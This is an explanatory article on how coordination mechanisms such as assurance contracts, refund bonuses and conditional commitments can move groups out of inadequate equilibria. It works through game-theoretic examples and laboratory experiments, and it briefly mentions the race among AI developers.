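# Coordination mechanisms for escaping inadequate equilibria, and their use for AI

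## What is an inadequate equilibrium, and why can't its members simply leave?

An inadequate equilibrium is a stable arrangement that is worse for the people in it than another they could reach together. In academic publishing, a common example, many researchers would rather publish in free, open journals than in expensive closed ones, but hiring committees give more weight to the closed ones, so a researcher who switches alone risks their career. Coordination mechanisms are ways to move a whole group out of such an equilibrium at once. They include assurance contracts, which are pledges that bind only if enough other people pledge; markets in which traders bet on what a policy would do; and standards or laws that give everyone the same target. More recently, some researchers and policymakers have asked whether these mechanisms could help with the race to build advanced AI, in which a developer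 may want to slow down, but not while its rivals continue.

The phrase "inadequate equilibrium" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. His 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* takes its cases from hospitals, universities, venture capital and elections. MIRI noted in *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* that the book is not about AI. The underlying theory is standard game theory, which predates the book and is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

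### The basic games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. Where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. A Nash equilibrium can be good or bad for the people in it. To judge which, economists ask whether a Pareto improvement is available, meaning a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue, so both gain by swapping.

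Now suppose that each must decide alone whether to hand over a cap, and that both would rather have two caps than one. If Rose hands hers over, Bill does best to keep his own and have two. If she doesn't, he still does best to keep his, since otherwise he has none. The same is true for Rose, so both keep the caps they like less. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. (The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects to confess against each other.) The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to keep their caps. Trust doesn't change this, because Bill does better to keep his cap even if he is certain that Rose will hand hers over.

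Trust matters a great deal in a coordination game, because each person wants to make the better move only if enough others do. In the stag hunt, the usual example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and it is worth 4 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases hares gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A hunter should go for the stag only if he thinks his partner is more than 75% likely to do the same, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. If he has no idea what his partner will do, and so treats the two possibilities as equally likely, he should hunt hare. Two people with identical interests can therefore settle on the worse outcome and stay there.

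A threshold public good falls between these two games. It is a benefit that appears only when enough people contribute, and then reaches everyone, including those who didn't contribute. Suppose 25 people all favour a proposal that needs 13 votes, but voting is a nuisance. A supporter who knows that exactly 12 others will vote should vote too. If fewer than 12 others vote, the proposal fails even with her vote, and if more than 12 do, it passes without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two equilibria in games of this kind, one where nobody contributes and one where just enough people do. To reach the better one, each supporter needs a fairly exact idea of how many others will vote, which is plausible in a committee but not in a national election.

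Whether members can leave an inadequate equilibrium depends on what they expect of each other, and private knowledge may not be enough. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has. Once a student says it out loud, each knows that the others know, which can change what they do even though they have learned nothing new about the instructor.

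Yudkowsky, in *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, shows how an arrangement can persist because nobody has made such an announcement. He imagines a world where people believe the best entrepreneurs have red hair. A start-up needs several rounds of funding and will fail if it misses one, so an early investor who thinks hair colour is irrelevant will still turn down a blonde founder if she expects later investors to do so. Those investors may privately agree that hair colour is irrelevant but refuse for the same reason, so the discrimination can continue after everyone who believed in it has gone. He finds the same structure in elections where the candidate with the most votes wins. A voter who prefers Carol, then Bob, then Alice will vote for Bob if he expects Carol to come third, and Carol comes third partly because her supporters reason this way.

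### Yudkowsky's three sources

Yudkowsky traces inadequacy to three sources: decision-makers who do not benefit from the right decision, asymmetric information, and bad Nash equilibria. *Book Review*, an online summary of his book, points out that these categories are loose and serve largely as a memory aid. They are still useful because the tools for escape differ by source.

His example of decision-makers who do not benefit is hospitals. Infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, killed about 60,000 patients a year in the United States, by the figures he uses. A five-item checklist that included hand-washing could halve the infections, but hospitals took years to adopt it. Patients stood to benefit, but the people who would have had to enforce the checklist had very little to gain. Adoption did eventually widen, and *Book Review* suggests that a key reason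 may have been the Affordable Care Act, which linked federal payments to infection rates. The general remedy is to change what the decision-maker gains or loses, through law, liability or a funder's rules. Futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters choose the goals and decision markets choose the policies, goes further by taking the choice of policy away from the official.

With asymmetric information, a decision-maker may want to do the right thing but be unable to tell whom to believe. In the textbook example, a sound used car is worth $10,000, but a buyer who cannot rule out a hidden fault offers only $8,000, so the honest seller won't sell. Telling the buyer that the car is fine does not help, because a dishonest seller would say the same. Prediction markets and decision markets are attempts to solve this problem. Traders lose the money they stake on a forecast if it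 is wrong, which gives strangers some reason to take the resulting price seriously.

A bad Nash equilibrium can persist even when decision-makers have good incentives and everyone knows of an arrangement that would benefit them all, because nobody gains by switching alone. Mechanisms for this problem include assurance contracts, conditional pledges (promises to act if named others do the same) and focal points (options people converge on because each expects the others to pick them). They work mainly by changing what people expect others to do, or what they lose if those expectations are wrong. Refund bonuses also change the payoffs by paying the people who pledged if the target is missed.

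Yudkowsky reserves "inadequate" for cases in which a better *stable* state exists and people have failed to reach it. A one-off prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because mutual cooperation would not last even if the players reached it. Popular writing on the subject often ignores this distinction. The essayist Scott Alexander calls coordination failures in general "Moloch", after a poem by Allen Ginsberg. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* fairly objects that his examples, which range from the prisoner's dilemma to cancer and capitalist competition, have little in common beyond a vague sense that everyone would gain by coordinating. Incentives also do not explain everything, since many scientists challenged weak statistical habits in their fields on their own time, before any large funder paid them to.

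### A hundred researchers and two journals

Suppose a hundred researchers publish in a closed journal, and an open rival will succeed if 60 of them move. The reward for staying is 5 if the move fails and 3 if it succeeds, because the old journal is then in decline. The reward for moving is 8 if the move succeeds and 0 if it fails. The last row of the table shows a variant with a different reward for staying.

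| One researcher's choice | 58 or fewer others move | Exactly 59 others move | 60 or more others move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Stay, if those left behind gain most | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the chance of success is *p*, moving is worth 8*p* on average, and staying is worth 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 2*p*. Moving is better when 8*p* exceeds 5 − 2*p*, which means success must be more than 50% likely. This calculation ignores, for now, the small chance of being the sixtieth mover, whose decision determines the result.

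Two outcomes are stable. If all hundred members stay, each gets 5, and anyone who leaves alone gets 0. If all hundred move, each gets 8, and anyone who stays behind gets 3. A split does not last. If 30 move, they get nothing and go back. If 70 move, the other 30 would each gain 5 by following them. So the group can stay at 5 each indefinitely without anyone being foolish, even when they can all see that moving together would give them 8 each.

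A 50% chance of success is a harder requirement than it may sound, because it concerns the whole group and not the individual colleague. If each of the hundred tossed a fair coin, 60 or more would move only about 3% of the time, and moving would be worth roughly 0.3, compared with almost 5 for staying. If each moved with a probability of 55%, the open journal would still succeed less than one time in five. At 65%, it would succeed nearly nine times in ten. A small shift in what people expect of one another can therefore change moving from a bad choice to a clearly good one, and a rumour that a few prominent colleagues are wavering can reverse the change.

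In this version, a believable date is enough. If the researchers agree to move on 1 January and each believes the others will do so, each will want to move, and nobody has to enforce the agreement. The hard part is creating that belief. Eighty emails in favour of open publishing do not create it, because a person can favour the change and still wait to see who goes first.

Real journals are harder to leave than in this example, because the payoffs also depend on people outside the hundred. Tenure committees favour the closed journals because the best academics publish there, and the academics publish there because the committees favour them, so both groups would have to change. In a few cases, though, a whole editorial board has resigned and founded a new journal, and the field has followed.

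The example also assumes that all hundred researchers want to move to the same journal. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes a game in which Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. Meeting at her favourite is worth 20 to her and 10 to him, meeting at his is worth the reverse, and an evening apart is worth 1 or 2 to each. Neither meeting place is a Pareto improvement on the other. If the researchers had three open journals to choose from, with rival camps behind each, they could all be willing to leave and still fail to move together because they had no way of choosing which journal to join.

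### When staying behind pays best

Now suppose that the closed journal keeps its prestige after the others go and has more room for the papers of those who remain, so that staying pays 10 if the move succeeds, with the other payoffs unchanged. Everyone still prefers the outcome in which all move (8 each) to the one in which all stay (5 each). But staying is now worth 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 5*p*, which is more than 8*p* for every possible *p*. The gap narrows from 5 points when *p* is 0 to 2 points when *p* is 1, so even someone certain that the others will move does better by staying.

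Agreeing on a date is no longer enough. Even if all hundred promise to move on 1 January and believe one another, each can reason that the open journal will succeed without her. They all stay, and it fails. David Hume described the same difficulty in 1740 with two farmers who need each other's help to harvest corn that ripens at different times, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through step by step. Although the farmers understand each other perfectly, the one with the later crop sees that her neighbour will gain nothing by returning her help once he has had it. So neither helps the other, and corn rots in both fields.

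This logic has one exception, which is when exactly 60 researchers move. None of them then wants to go back, because the open journal would fail and she would get 5 instead of 8, and the other 40 are content with their 10. But a researcher gains only 3 if her move brings the total to 60, and she loses 2 if 60 others have already moved. Even if she were certain that at least 59 others would move, she would have to think it more than 40% likely that the number was exactly 59. When a hundred people decide independently, that probability is never above about 8%. A signed list of exactly 60 names could make each signature decisive, but it wouldn't settle who volunteers to sign.

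A penalty works more directly. If a funder docks 3 points from anyone who still publishes in the closed journal after the open one has succeeded, staying is worth 7, less than the 8 from moving, and "all move" becomes stable. But with these payoffs, moving is worthwhile only if the open journal is more than five-sixths likely to succeed, so the researchers need the date as well as the penalty to reach that outcome.

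Repetition can partly replace a funder. When the same people face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, for instance if each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. The free-rider problem then resembles a stag hunt. This argument is more convincing for two farmers than for a hundred authors, who may not notice one colleague's defection and would have to ruin their own journal to punish it.

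Four questions help in judging any tool for getting a group out of an inadequate equilibrium: whether it changes what people expect others to do, whether it changes the payoffs, whether it supplies information about which arrangement is better, and who enforces it. A public date for switching journals changes expectations, which is enough in the original journal game but doesn't help once staying behind has a payoff of 10. A betting market on whether the open journal would raise citation counts supplies information, which helps only if the researchers are unsure whether it would. The funder's penalty changes payoffs, but it works only if the funder can see where people publish, has the power to penalize them, and is still willing to do so when the researcher is a star.

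## How do assurance contracts and refund bonuses work?

An agreed date will move the hundred researchers only if each believes the others will keep to it. An assurance contract requires less trust, because it binds nobody unless enough of them pledge. The organiser announces a target and a deadline. If the pledges are in money, a third party holds the money in escrow until the deadline. If the pledges reach the target, the third party pays the organiser and the project goes ahead. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter doesn't use escrow. It charges backers' cards only after the deadline, and only if the project has met its goal.

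### Signing up for the open journal

Suppose the researchers circulate a pledge to move to the open journal, and the pledge takes effect only if at least 60 of them sign by 1 December. As in the original game, moving is worth 8 if the open journal succeeds, and staying is worth 5 if it fails and 3 if it succeeds.

| One researcher's choice | 58 or fewer others sign | Exactly 59 others sign | 60 or more others sign |
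|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Don't sign | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A researcher who signs never does worse than one who doesn't. If 58 or fewer colleagues sign, the pledge lapses, she keeps publishing in the closed journal, and she gets the same payoff of 5 as everyone else. Any chance of success therefore makes signing the better choice, whereas moving without a pledge made sense only if she thought success was more than 50% likely.

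That doesn't guarantee 60 signatures. A researcher who expects only a handful of others to sign gets 5 either way, so a slight worry about how the closed journal's editors will react could stop her from signing. The organiser also has to set the right target. If the target is 50 but the open journal needs 60, and 55 researchers sign, they are committed to a move that fails, and each gets 0 instead of 5. A target of 80 protects the signers but is harder to reach. Pledges of action also need a different kind of enforcement from pledges of money, because a third party can't hold a promise to publish elsewhere the way it can hold money.

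### Why a dike is harder

A pledge is less effective when people can enjoy the result without contributing to it. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) describes a town that will flood unless its residents raise a dike to six feet. A resident has two reasons to stay at home. If too few others turn up, she wastes her effort, and if enough do, they will protect her anyway. To separate these reasons, Tabarrok imagines townspeople who would never knowingly free-ride but don't know this about one another. They might still all stay at home because each fears working on a dike that never gets finished.

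The mayor can remove that fear by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. Residents will still be tempted to free-ride, because in Tabarrok's numbers a resident gets 900 by helping to build the dike and 950 if the others build it without her. The mayor could instead start work only if everyone agrees to help, so that no resident can get the dike without helping. But if a resident expects even one other person to refuse, she gains nothing by agreeing, so nobody agreeing is still an equilibrium. For 25 residents, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

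In a smaller case, the dike needs some of the residents to pay but not all. Ten neighbours each value a dike at 100, and it costs 360, so it needs six of them to pay 60 each. An organiser offers an assurance contract: each pledger pays 60 if at least six pledge, and nobody pays if fewer do. When exactly six pledge, each of them comes out 40 ahead and the other four gain 100 each. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and there are 210 ways to pick the six. But every outcome in which four or fewer pledge is also an equilibrium, because one more pledge would still not bring the total to six. There are 386 of these, and in all of them the neighbours get no dike.

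### The refund bonus

Tabarrok's solution was to add a refund bonus, and he calls the result a dominant assurance contract. For example, the organiser might promise each pledger a bonus of 5 if the drive misses its target.

| One neighbour's choice | 4 or fewer others pledge | Exactly 5 others pledge | 6 or more others pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, no bonus | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Pledge, bonus of 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
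| Don't pledge | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Pledging is now the better choice if at most five others pledge, and free-riding is better if six or more do. If three neighbours have pledged, any of the other seven would gain 5 by joining them. If five have, a sixth gains 40. If seven have, any one of them could withdraw and get 100 instead of 40, because the remaining six would still pay for the dike. So exactly six people pay in every pure equilibrium, meaning one where nobody randomises. The bonus eliminates all 386 failing equilibria, and the organiser doesn't pay it in any of the equilibria that remain. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run without ever paying out.

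The word "dominant" comes from a stricter version in which everyone has to pay. If the ten neighbours share the cost at 36 each and the drive needs all ten, a neighbour who pledges gets 64 if the others all pledge and 5 if any of them doesn't. One who refuses gets nothing, so pledging is best whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) uses a similar example, with a good worth $100 and a payment of $80, to argue that donating always leaves the donor better off. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, likewise calls contributing "always a good move". Neither claim holds when the drive can succeed without some of the contributors. A neighbour who expects six others to pledge for the dike is 60 worse off if she joins them.

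Requiring everyone to pledge prevents free-riding, but in practice one neighbour who is abroad, or who dislikes the organiser, can make the whole drive fail. A refund bonus is still useful under this rule, because it gives people a reason to pledge even when they expect someone else to refuse. One commenter on *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, an online post about these contracts, overlooked this in calling unanimity the easy case, in which nobody can free-ride and so nobody needs a bonus.

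### What if the neighbours have to guess?

With a target of six, the contract doesn't settle which six neighbours pay, and each would rather be one of the other four. If they can't talk, and all reason in the same way, they may end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each pledges with some probability. That probability has to make pledging and not pledging equally good on average, or everyone would switch to whichever was better. If *X* is the number of the other nine who pledge, the condition is:

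5 × P(*X* ≤ 4) + 40 × P(*X* ≥ 5) = 100 × P(*X* ≥ 6)

In the mixed equilibrium, each neighbour pledges with a probability of about 47%, and the drive succeeds only about 31% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are 42% and 20%, so the bonus helps here too, but the drive still usually fails. Each neighbour gains about 20 on average, compared with 64 when exactly six pay. Raising the bonus to 20 would lift the success rate to about 45% but cost the organiser more. Tabarrok leaves mixed equilibria out of his analysis because he argues that they never arise in the full game, where the organiser does best to require everyone to pay.

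The organiser bears the risk, because she pays the bonuses when the neighbours fail to coordinate. A failed drive has at most five pledgers, so a bonus of 5 costs her at most 25. In the mixed equilibrium she pays about 13 per drive on average and takes in about 10 from drives where more than six people pledge, which leaves her slightly out of pocket. She could cover the difference by charging a little more than the dike costs. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) suggests that an outside patron could take on that risk by guaranteeing the bonuses, much as donors already put up matching funds for charities.

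### Pledging only for the bonus

A bonus may attract people who hope the drive will fail. This does little harm among the ten neighbours, because if five of them pledge only to collect 5 each, a sixth gains 40 by completing the drive. A stranger who has no use for a dike loses 60 if the drive succeeds, so he gains from pledging only if he thinks the chance of success is less than one in thirteen (at exactly that chance, an expected loss of 60/13 cancels an expected bonus of 5 × 12/13). Bonus hunters will therefore pledge to drives that look hopeless, and an organiser who promises bonuses on a hopeless drive should expect to pay them.

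That cost can help people judge whether a project is good. An ordinary refund protects backers if the funding drive fails, but not if the product is bad, as some crowdfunded products have been, including the Coolest Cooler. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organisers with good projects will be more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it. They tested this with 168 students. Each project needed money from two investors. A good one returned $3 on a $1 stake, a bad one lost the stake, and money kept out of both returned a safe $1.50. If only one person invested, a project with a bonus paid that person $1 on top of the refund.

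When the students playing entrepreneurs could choose whether to offer bonuses, they did so for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. In these sessions, 45.9% of good projects were funded, compared with 17.5% when a computer assigned bonuses at random. About 13% of bad projects were funded in both kinds of session. Since bonuses were about equally common in both, most of the improvement must have come from what the choice to offer one revealed about the project. There were only two investors, though, and two people can coordinate much more easily than two hundred.

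### When people value the dike differently

The example depends heavily on the neighbours valuing the dike equally. Suppose instead that five of them value it at 100 and five at 50. Together they value it at 750, more than twice what it costs, but nobody in the second group will pay 60 for it. In the only pure equilibrium, the first five pledge, nobody joins them, the drive fails and the organiser pays out 25. She could have avoided this by asking for eight payers at 45 each, which raises the same 360 at a price all ten would accept, but to know that she would have needed to know what the dike was worth to them.

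Tabarrok considers a version of this problem in which each person's valuation is private and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An organiser who wants to maximise her profit then sets the target at about half the group, and the drive succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. She now sometimes has to pay the bonus. With 101 people, a target of 51 and a price of 0.5, the bonus is about 0.5, so she pays out about 25 if the drive falls one person short. Her average profit is about 2. She could lower the price and the bonus together and expect the same profit with less money at stake. Success becomes more likely if valuations are close together, because the organiser can then pick a price that nearly everyone will pay.

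As the group grows, the organizer's profit shrinks relative to the good's total value. Her profit comes entirely from the chance that the drive lands exactly on target, the only case where every pledger knows that the good depends on him, and that chance is smaller in larger groups. Tabarrok describes profit as proportional to the size of the group, but in his formula it grows with the square root of the size. For 101 people, the profit of 2 is about 4% of what the good is worth to them all. For 10,000 people, it is about 20, or 0.4%. The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

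The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no decentralised price system could determine how much of a public good to provide, since each person gains by understating what it is worth to him. In August 2026, Tabarrok's post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presented refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion. The challenge is partial at best, because Tabarrok's 1998 paper concentrates on getting people to contribute, which it treats as a separate problem from getting them to reveal their valuations. He recommends the contract for goods whose right size engineers can estimate in advance, such as a bridge or a lighthouse.

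### Two-minute crowdfunding in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports the most detailed test. Groups of ten Purdue University students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, which each student privately valued at between 20 and 100. They could see the running total and contribute as often as they liked, but they couldn't take money back. Some projects offered no bonus. Others offered a refund bonus of 20% of a person's contributions, counting either all contributions or only those made in the first minute.

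| Bonus | Drives that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed drives | Average bonus cost per drive | Organiser's average return if the project costs 273 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 20%, at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 | 3.1 |
| 20%, first minute only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 | 16.4 |

Without a bonus, 43.5% of drives succeeded, compared with 60.5% with an any-time bonus and 67% with an early one. The any-time bonus raised the success rate by 39% and the early bonus raised it by 54%, so only the early bonus fits the claim that bonuses can raise success rates by 50% or more. Both increases are larger than chance would explain, but the difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance.

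The two bonuses differ more clearly in how quickly drives reach their targets. With an any-time bonus, people tended to wait, and many drives ended in a rush to contribute in the last few seconds. A drive usually reaches a point where one person would gain by covering whatever is still missing, but waiting left little time for anyone to do so. The typical successful drive took 110 of its 120 seconds with the any-time bonus and 58 with the early bonus. In the drives without a bonus, people who saw little early giving were less likely to contribute later, and the drive often collapsed. Benjamin Franklin similarly advised fundraisers to start with the people who are sure to give, then show their names to the doubtful.

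An organiser who offered the early bonus did about as well financially as one who offered none, since the difference between 16.4 and 15.4 is well within the margin of error. Cason and colleagues also tried five other designs, such as a fixed payment to the first five people who gave at least 50. All five succeeded more often (48% to 63% of the time) than the design without a bonus (43.5%), but the improvement was statistically clear for only two of them.

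Bonuses may be less effective outside the laboratory. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, well above the target, so the experiment provides little evidence about fundraising drives with the wrong target or a dubious purpose. The comparison may also overstate the bonus's effect. Students always had two projects to choose from, and every project without a bonus ran alongside one with a bonus, so some of the gap could come from money that would otherwise have gone to the project without one. In a regression that accounted for the rival project, the advantage was still about 12 percentage points for the any-time bonus and 19 for the early one.

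Earlier results were less impressive. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas published the first laboratory test in 2017, in which people contributed without seeing what others had given. Cato Unbound cites it as showing that the contracts increase the supply of public goods, but Liu and colleagues read the same results as showing no significant improvement except in some special conditions and periods. In a 2019 experiment with several projects competing for money, Cason and Zubrickas found that bonuses substantially increased success, even after allowing for their cost. Seeing the total rise may help the bonus work.

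Refunds may matter less when a partly funded project still does some good than when it is useless, like a half-built dike. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), a laboratory experiment, every contribution had some value and the group earned more once it passed a threshold. Almost all the groups passed the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly.

### Holdouts and hayfields

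A developer who needs several adjoining plots of land faces a similar problem, because each owner wants to let the others sell first and then demand a higher price. Collins and Isaac's *Holdout* (2012) found in the laboratory that this can reliably block deals that would have benefited everyone. In an experiment published by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas in 2026 and summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground*, owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. In the second half of the sessions, owners made 35% more sales with the bonus than without it, and the sale reached its threshold nearly twice as often. By then participants had had time to learn the game, whereas an owner selling a house gets only one try. As with the dike, owners who stayed out could earn more than those who agreed, and theory predicted that the bonus would help even if owners randomised between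 selling and staying out.

Liu and colleagues tested larger bonuses for a different purpose, paying farmers to manage their land in ways that help wildlife. In their laboratory experiment, 222 students in groups of about five to seven could fund up to six units of a public good, each costing 10 per member. Depending on the version, anyone who had pledged at least 10 towards the first unit that failed got the pledge back plus a bonus of 10, a bonus of 14, or one that started at 18 and fell to 10. It is hard for a whole group to pledge only for the bonus, because if all six members of a group pledge the 10 needed to qualify, they have paid the 60 that the unit costs. The bonuses made groups significantly more likely to fund the good and left them better off.

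The researchers then ran a pilot on a ten-acre hayfield, asking people to pay for a delay in the harvest so that bobolinks, a grassland bird, could finish nesting. The bonus seemed to help, but too few people took part to support a firm conclusion. Outside the laboratory, an organiser first has to get people to respond. *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* reports that its author's own drive, which offered a refund bonus, raised nearly three times its target. Most of the money arrived after Tabarrok had publicised the project on his blog, so it is hard to tell how much the bonus contributed.

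## Can people pledge actions on condition that others act too?

When people pledge acts instead of money, the organiser has nothing to hold in escrow and must rely on their word. After the drive reaches its target, some may do nothing, some may act years late, and others may do only part of what they promised and claim to have kept their pledge. For example, a researcher could send the open journal her weakest paper each year and keep sending her best to the closed one.

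The temptation to renege depends on the payoffs. In the original journal game, a signer who trusts the others to move has no reason to renege. In a version where those who stay behind gain the most, she gains 2 by reneging, as long as at least 60 others move.

Some signers will also fall ill, change jobs or lose interest, so an organiser needs more than 60 signatures for 60 people to move. If each signer independently has an 80% chance of moving, 75 signatures give only a slightly better than even chance that at least 60 will move. For a 95% chance, the organiser needs about 82.

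### Doing what the other side does

A pledge to move if 60 people sign has a single threshold. A reciprocal pledge ties how much one person does to how much others do. For example, a researcher might offer to review as many papers for the open journal as her colleague does, or an AI company might promise to pause for as long as its rivals pause. This gives some protection against half-kept promises, since each person has to do less if the others do less. It also suits how many people already behave. Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, note that many people in laboratory experiments give more to a shared project when others give more, or when they expect others to.

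Conditional pledges don't always determine a single outcome. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) consider two people in a prisoner's dilemma who each commit to doing whatever the other does. Their commitments are satisfied if both cooperate or if both defect. If one of them instead commits to doing the opposite of what the other does, no outcome satisfies both commitments. Similarly, two shops can't both keep a promise to undercut any competitor by $50, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

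They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other person's commitment, not on the other person's eventual action. A shop's advertisement would have to give a definite price for every advertisement its rival might print, and the newspaper would reject any advertisement that didn't.

They illustrate this with a divorcing couple in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, and can handle the case alone or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The table gives one spouse's payoff, with illustrative values of 3 for being aggressive towards someone who cooperates, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual aggression and 0 for cooperating with someone aggressive.

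| One spouse's choice | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other cooperates, no lawyer | Other is aggressive, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, no lawyer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Be aggressive, no lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column. If both spouses hire one, they cooperate and get 2 each. If the husband then switched to a tough lawyer, his wife's lawyer would become aggressive too, and his payoff would fall to 1. But both hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because no choice earns more than 1 against a tough lawyer. The plain assurance contract has the same weakness, because the drive can fail even though signing never hurts.

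Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can work in many situations besides divorce. For any two-player game with a finite number of choices, one set of conditional commitments can support, as an equilibrium, any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. Repeated play can support the same outcomes, but conditional commitments do so even when the players meet only once. The result extends to larger groups if the other members can coordinate their response to a defector.

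The same approach can settle who gives way. In another of their examples, two parents want custody of a child. The one who gets it receives 3, the other 2, and both receive nothing if they can't agree. They sign a contract under which each submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope. The first parent gets custody if the numbers match, and the second does if they differ. A parent who picks at random expects 2.5 whatever the other writes. The ten neighbours who needed six people to pay for a dike could similarly agree to draw lots, which would be worth 64 to each on average, provided all ten sign and the six who lose then pay.

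These commitments must be binding, and the other side must be able to read them. If the wife's lawyer can't tell which type of lawyer the husband has hired, she can't condition her actions on his choice. If the husband can overrule his flexible lawyer at the last minute, he will be tempted to turn aggressive and take 3. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs, which may not be natural in real life. Legal contracts come close, but the parties have to choose the same one. A buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of possible contracts would be unlikely to do that without talking first.

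*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when people have private information, conditional commitments can support only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* is about computer agents that can inspect one another. It proves that letting them also commit to disclose private information on certain conditions sometimes removes the remaining inefficiency.

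Conditional commitments can also benefit a group at other people's expense. If every shop promises to match any competitor's price, none can win business by cutting prices. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller.

### Letting each person set a condition

Andreas Reischmann, an economist at Heidelberg University, designed a mechanism in which each person names the number of others who must contribute before they will. If several outcomes satisfy everyone's conditions, the mechanism picks the one with the most contributions. So if five people all say "only if the other four do", all five contribute, even though nobody contributing would also satisfy their conditions. Unlike with an assurance contract, the organiser doesn't have to guess the right target in advance. If one person refuses outright, the other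 four can lower their conditions and go ahead without him.

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) tested this on 195 people, mainly students, in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points to keep or contribute, and each contribution gave every group member 6 points. If all five contributed, each got 30 points. If only four did, they got 24 each, and the fifth, who kept their 10, got 34. Without conditions, a person always got 4 more points by keeping their 10 than by contributing them.

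Nash equilibrium does little to predict how many people will contribute, because any number except one can be stable. Reischmann predicted that groups would move towards four or five contributors. Suppose three people contribute, each on condition that two others do. They get 18 each, while the two free-riders get 28. A free-rider risks nothing by offering to contribute only if all four others do, since she would then get 30 instead of 28. If both free-riders make this offer, all five contribute. But if four are already contributing, the last free-rider gets 34 and has no reason to join and get 30 instead.

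Some groups knew that everyone benefited equally from the project. In the others, each person had a 20% chance of getting nothing from it, and people knew only whether they themselves would benefit. The table shows how often people who benefited from the project contributed to it in the last ten rounds.

| What group members knew | With conditions | Voluntary giving |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits equally | 93% (8 groups) | 60% (7 groups) |
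| Only whether they benefit themselves | 81% (12 groups) | 53% (12 groups) |

Contributions were similar in the early rounds, then fell in the groups with voluntary giving. When everyone benefited equally, every group using conditions had at least four contributors in each of the last four rounds. When people knew only their own situation, contributions dropped sharply at the end. Reischmann attributes this partly to people who tried to free-ride on a stable group and made the arrangement collapse. Strict conditions protect contributors, but they let one or two defectors stop everyone else from contributing.

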